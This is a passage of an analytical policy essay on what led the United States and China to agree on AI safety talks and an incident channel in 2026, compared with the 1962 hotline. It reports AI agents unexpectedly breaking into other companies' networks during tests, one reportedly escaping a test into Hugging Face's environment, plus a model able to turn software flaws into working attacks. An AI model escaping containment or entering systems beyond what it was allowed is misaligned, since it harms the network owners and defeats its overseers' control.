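Mythos is the most plausible cause of the May agreement. Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, written days before the summit by a participant in unofficial US-Chinese talks, explains why the model alarmed officials. Mythos could reportedly turn the flaws it found into working attacks, and most of those flaws had not been fixed. Singapore's cybersecurity agency wrote to every critical infrastructure operator in the country, asking their boards to reassess their defences.

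Washington's attitude changed soon afterwards. The Trump administration had shown little interest in safety talks for most of the previous year, but on 24 April the Treasury official said the two sides would discuss AI safety and threats from non-state actors. A model that could help criminals break into almost any network fits well with both that agenda and Bessent's stated aim of keeping powerful models from such groups.

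Geopolitechs also suggests why American officials would go to Beijing over alarm about an American model. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thought Chinese models might be only six to twelve months behind Mythos. If Washington made its companies hold such models back and Beijing did not, criminals could get the same abilities from a Chinese model, and Chinese companies would catch up while American ones waited for approval.

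Mythos explains Beijing's behaviour less well than Washington's, but Beijing had less need to change its mind because Chinese leaders seem to have been willing to talk all along. The main question is therefore what changed in Washington. The two governments had agreed after Geneva to hold a second round of talks, but a few months later the Americans organised a meeting of AI safety institutes in San Francisco and did not invite China.

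Chinese officials may have seen Mythos as a better American weapon rather than a shared danger. In March, a month before Anthropic's announcement, the foreign ministry was already calling the United States the leading source of instability in cyberspace. Its spokesperson said this when a reporter asked about a plan for the Pentagon and AI companies to automatically scout China's power grids for weaknesses, according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson’s Remarks on the U.S. Using AI to Empower Cyberattacks* (2026).

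The Geopolitechs article places Mythos in a long line of shocks that led to new rules, from the Cuban Missile Crisis to Chernobyl. One of its examples shows how easily this reasoning goes wrong. The article says the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a consultancy misused Facebook data, gave momentum to the European Union's data protection law, the GDPR, but the EU adopted that law in 2016, two years before the scandal broke.

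### The Chinese ship

It is easy to make the same mistake about the ship incident, because CNN broke the story less than a week before the Washington summit. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, revealed that an intelligence report had circulated in the US military that spring, claiming that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

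An analyst at US Special Operations Command had used a chatbot to examine information about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to put the findings into the usual format, and the officers who received them took them for ordinary intelligence. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* reports that four of CNN's anonymous sources said the military had moved towards intercepting the ship, and two said armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials looked at the report more closely, discovered the error and called off the boarding.

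The claim that the report "almost started a war" is one anonymous source's opinion, and an earlier case suggests that a bitter quarrel was more likely. In 1993 the United States accused a Chinese ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. Inspectors searched it in Saudi Arabia and found none. Chinese officials resented the affair for years, but nobody fired a shot. An armed boarding during a war would have been more dangerous than that search, particularly if the crew had resisted.

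The incident is unlikely to have caused the May agreement. Its exact date is not public, so it may have happened after the summit. If it happened before, some American officers knew about it, but nothing suggests that the people preparing the AI talks did. Beijing also had to agree to the talks, and it had no obvious way of learning about the incident. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* reports that the US military stopped before taking any action on the water and that the ship continued its voyage. The crew might have noticed aircraft, but they could not have guessed that a chatbot's error was the reason.

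Beijing responded mildly to CNN's report. When a reporter asked about it on 21 September, the foreign ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said he was "not aware" of the matter, according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 21, 2026* (2026). But the state-run Global Times had covered the story the night before, so Guo's answer looks like a way of avoiding the subject. It is little evidence of what Chinese officials knew in the spring.

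*False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), a Global Times article, quoted Chinese analysts who saw the incident as a reason for the two countries to work together on AI safety. The article did not treat it as an outrage. One of the analysts, Shen Yi of Fudan University, warned that AI's military advantages become risks when speed comes before verification.

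Beijing had been blunter in April about a different ship, which American forces really had intercepted. Trump suggested it might have been carrying a "gift from China" to Iran, and Guo dismissed the claim, according to Lokmat Times' *China rebukes Trump over claim of "gift" to Iran on seized ship* (2026). By 21 September Beijing had more to lose from a quarrel, because it had just announced Xi's state visit to Washington.

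CNN's report also came too late to have caused the September talks. Two months earlier, Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026), citing Reuters, had described plans for a meeting before Xi's visit, with Bessent leading the American side. Bessent announced the American proposal for an incident channel on 20 September, only two days after CNN's story, so his team is unlikely to have devised it in response, though the story might have made negotiators keener on the idea that weekend.

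An AI incident channel would probably not have prevented the boarding. The officers did not know they had an AI incident until just before the operation, so they had no reason to use the channel earlier. The Shenzhen understanding on military decisions would not have stopped them either. Biddle (2026), in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care*, points out that the chatbot was under direct human supervision throughout. A person asked the question and passed on the answer, and other people planned the boarding. The operation would have satisfied Bessent's rule that a human must be involved.

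Better checking of intelligence would have helped more. CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before and that the US military has no common standard for catching them. Washington could adopt one without asking Beijing, but the Pentagon has not announced one and did not respond to CNN.

### The break-ins by AI agents

The break-ins became public too late to influence the May agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their software had unexpectedly entered other companies' networks during internal tests, but the first disclosure came in July. OpenAI's agent did not enter the Australian portal until June.

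The near misses had more chance of affecting what the two sides discussed in September. In July the industry analyst Paul Triolo expected the first session to define some basic terms, such as "frontier model". By September Washington wanted to discuss AI-directed cyberattacks and was proposing a system of alerts. Most of the near misses were disclosed between those dates, which suggests that they helped to shift the agenda. But the evidence is thin, because Triolo was an outsider predicting the agenda and the Wall Street Journal had already reported in May that the talks might cover models that behave unexpectedly.

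Some of the people calling for a channel did cite the break-ins. On 3 September Xiao used one of OpenAI's cases to argue for communication about AI incidents. An OpenAI agent had reportedly escaped from a test into an environment belonging to Hugging Face, an American company that hosts AI models. Xiao writes that an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped to contain the agent, and argues that this shows countries need one another when AI fails. It is a weak example of cooperation, since anyone can use an open model without Beijing's help. On 8 September, American agencies named Z.ai among six companies they accused of copying American models.

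The break-ins had clearer effects on US domestic politics. Members of the House proposed a law requiring a "kill switch" for AI systems, and Senator Bernie Sanders proposed halting AI development. Trump and some of his main allies opposed drastic curbs, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

Washington also showed that it could act alone. By 21 July the Trump administration had pressed Anthropic to disable worldwide access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It was reacting to a hacking incident linked to China, according to the Washington Examiner. This went further than the US-Chinese agreements, none of which restricts a model. It also supports the suspicion that frightened governments choose whatever is easiest, because pressing one American company is much simpler than negotiating with Beijing.

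### Other explanations for the talks

The two governments might have agreed to talk without any of these scares. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted in The Straits Times before the Shenzhen summit, said Trump's confidence in the American lead "gives him more leeway" to approve discussions with China. That fits Trump's remark after the May summit that Xi was surprised by how far ahead the Americans were. Bessent explained the talks differently in November, saying the need to manage new risks would grow as AI advances.

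Trump's confidence in the American lead explains why he was willing to talk better than it explains why he wanted to. If confidence were the main reason for the talks, Washington should have lost interest when the lead seemed to shrink. In July the Chinese model Kimi K3 shocked Silicon Valley, but officials went on preparing for September. Trump may not have been worried, as he still put the American lead at a year or more that month. Geopolitechs gives nearly the opposite explanation, that Americans felt more urgency because China was catching up. Both explanations could be right if a confident president approved talks that his worried officials wanted.

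The summit calendar explains more of the timing. Leaders who meet want something to announce, and a dialogue on AI is easy for them to agree to. Biden and Xi agreed to talks at their 2023 summit without any AI disaster to prompt them. Both agreements in 2026 also came at summits, and officials fitted the first session into their trade consultations. When a reporter asked on 22 September about the AI dialogue and a possible notification mechanism, Guo referred to the official summary of the trade talks (Chinese Foreign Ministry, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 22, 2026*, 2026).

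But a summit alone was not enough. Trump and Xi also met in South Korea in October 2025, when they settled their trade truce, but announced no AI dialogue. The most obvious change between that meeting and the one in Beijing was Mythos. One pair of summits is not much evidence, and other things had changed too, including the quality of Chinese models. Still, the comparison suggests that Mythos, more than the summit itself, got AI onto the agenda.

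The unofficial dialogues that began in 2019 may also have influenced the official talks. Geopolitechs reports that American experts in some unofficial exchanges were calling for early warnings, incident reports and shared information before the governments took up the idea. The dialogues continued throughout the time the Trump administration was ignoring the subject, so they cannot explain why it changed its mind in April 2026. They better explain the choice of an incident channel, which many people in both countries had already discussed.

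The most likely explanation for the May agreement is that American officials wanted to talk because of Mythos, and that the summit determined the date. That agreement and Xi's visit were enough to bring about the September meeting. The break-ins may have helped Bessent's team settle on a system of alerts.

Historians could test this with documents that neither government has released. If drafts of the Beijing agenda from March 2026 already included AI safety, Mythos was not the reason it was added. If the first draft of the American proposal for a notification system dates from before July, the publicly disclosed break-ins were not its source. Wording borrowed from an unofficial paper would be good evidence that the dialogues influenced the proposal. To assess the effect of the ship incident, historians would need its date and a list of the officials who heard about it.

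The next few months may help distinguish between the other explanations. If specialists keep meeting when the leaders have no summit planned, or after the tariff truce expires in January, the diplomatic calendar matters less than it seems. If Washington loses interest once a Chinese model takes a clear lead, Chan's explanation will look stronger.

### The response compared with 1962

Trump and Xi reached agreement faster than Kennedy and Khrushchev did, but their governments have been slower to carry it out. Within about six weeks of the Mythos announcement they had agreed to hold talks, and within six months they had agreed to set up a channel. After the Cuban Missile Crisis, Washington and Moscow took nearly eight months to sign the Hotline Agreement, then had the line working ten weeks later, by 30 August 1963. By early December 2026, ten weeks after the Washington summit, neither government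 had announced that the AI channel was open.

The difference in detail helps explain this. An annex to the Hotline Agreement specified the cable's route and the equipment at each end, so engineers could start work. The 2026 texts contain a promise of a channel but no description of it.

The leaders were also less involved in 2026. Kennedy and Khrushchev managed the missile crisis themselves and wrote to each other during it. Trump and Xi approved the AI talks but left the work to Bessent and He Lifeng. There is no public sign that either president contacted the other about Mythos, the ship or the break-ins at the time.

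The United States and China gave up nothing in 2026, unlike Kennedy and Khrushchev after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. The Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba, the United States removed its own from Turkey, and the following summer both countries stopped testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere.

The events of 2026 are consistent with the view that binding limits require a crisis. None of the three scares was nearly as dangerous as the Cuban missile crisis, so someone who holds that view would expect small agreements. But the events are evidence against the claim that two governments need a serious scare before they will set up a line of communication, since the US and China agreed to one after events that killed nobody. That evidence would be weaker if the channel stayed unfinished until an emergency.

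In 1962 both leaders also knew they were in the same crisis. In the ship incident only the Americans knew that anything had gone wrong, and because they kept it secret, it could not frighten China into an agreement. If the incident happened before the Beijing summit, American officials could have told the Chinese about it there, but they would have had to admit that the United States had nearly boarded a Chinese ship because of a chatbot's mistake.
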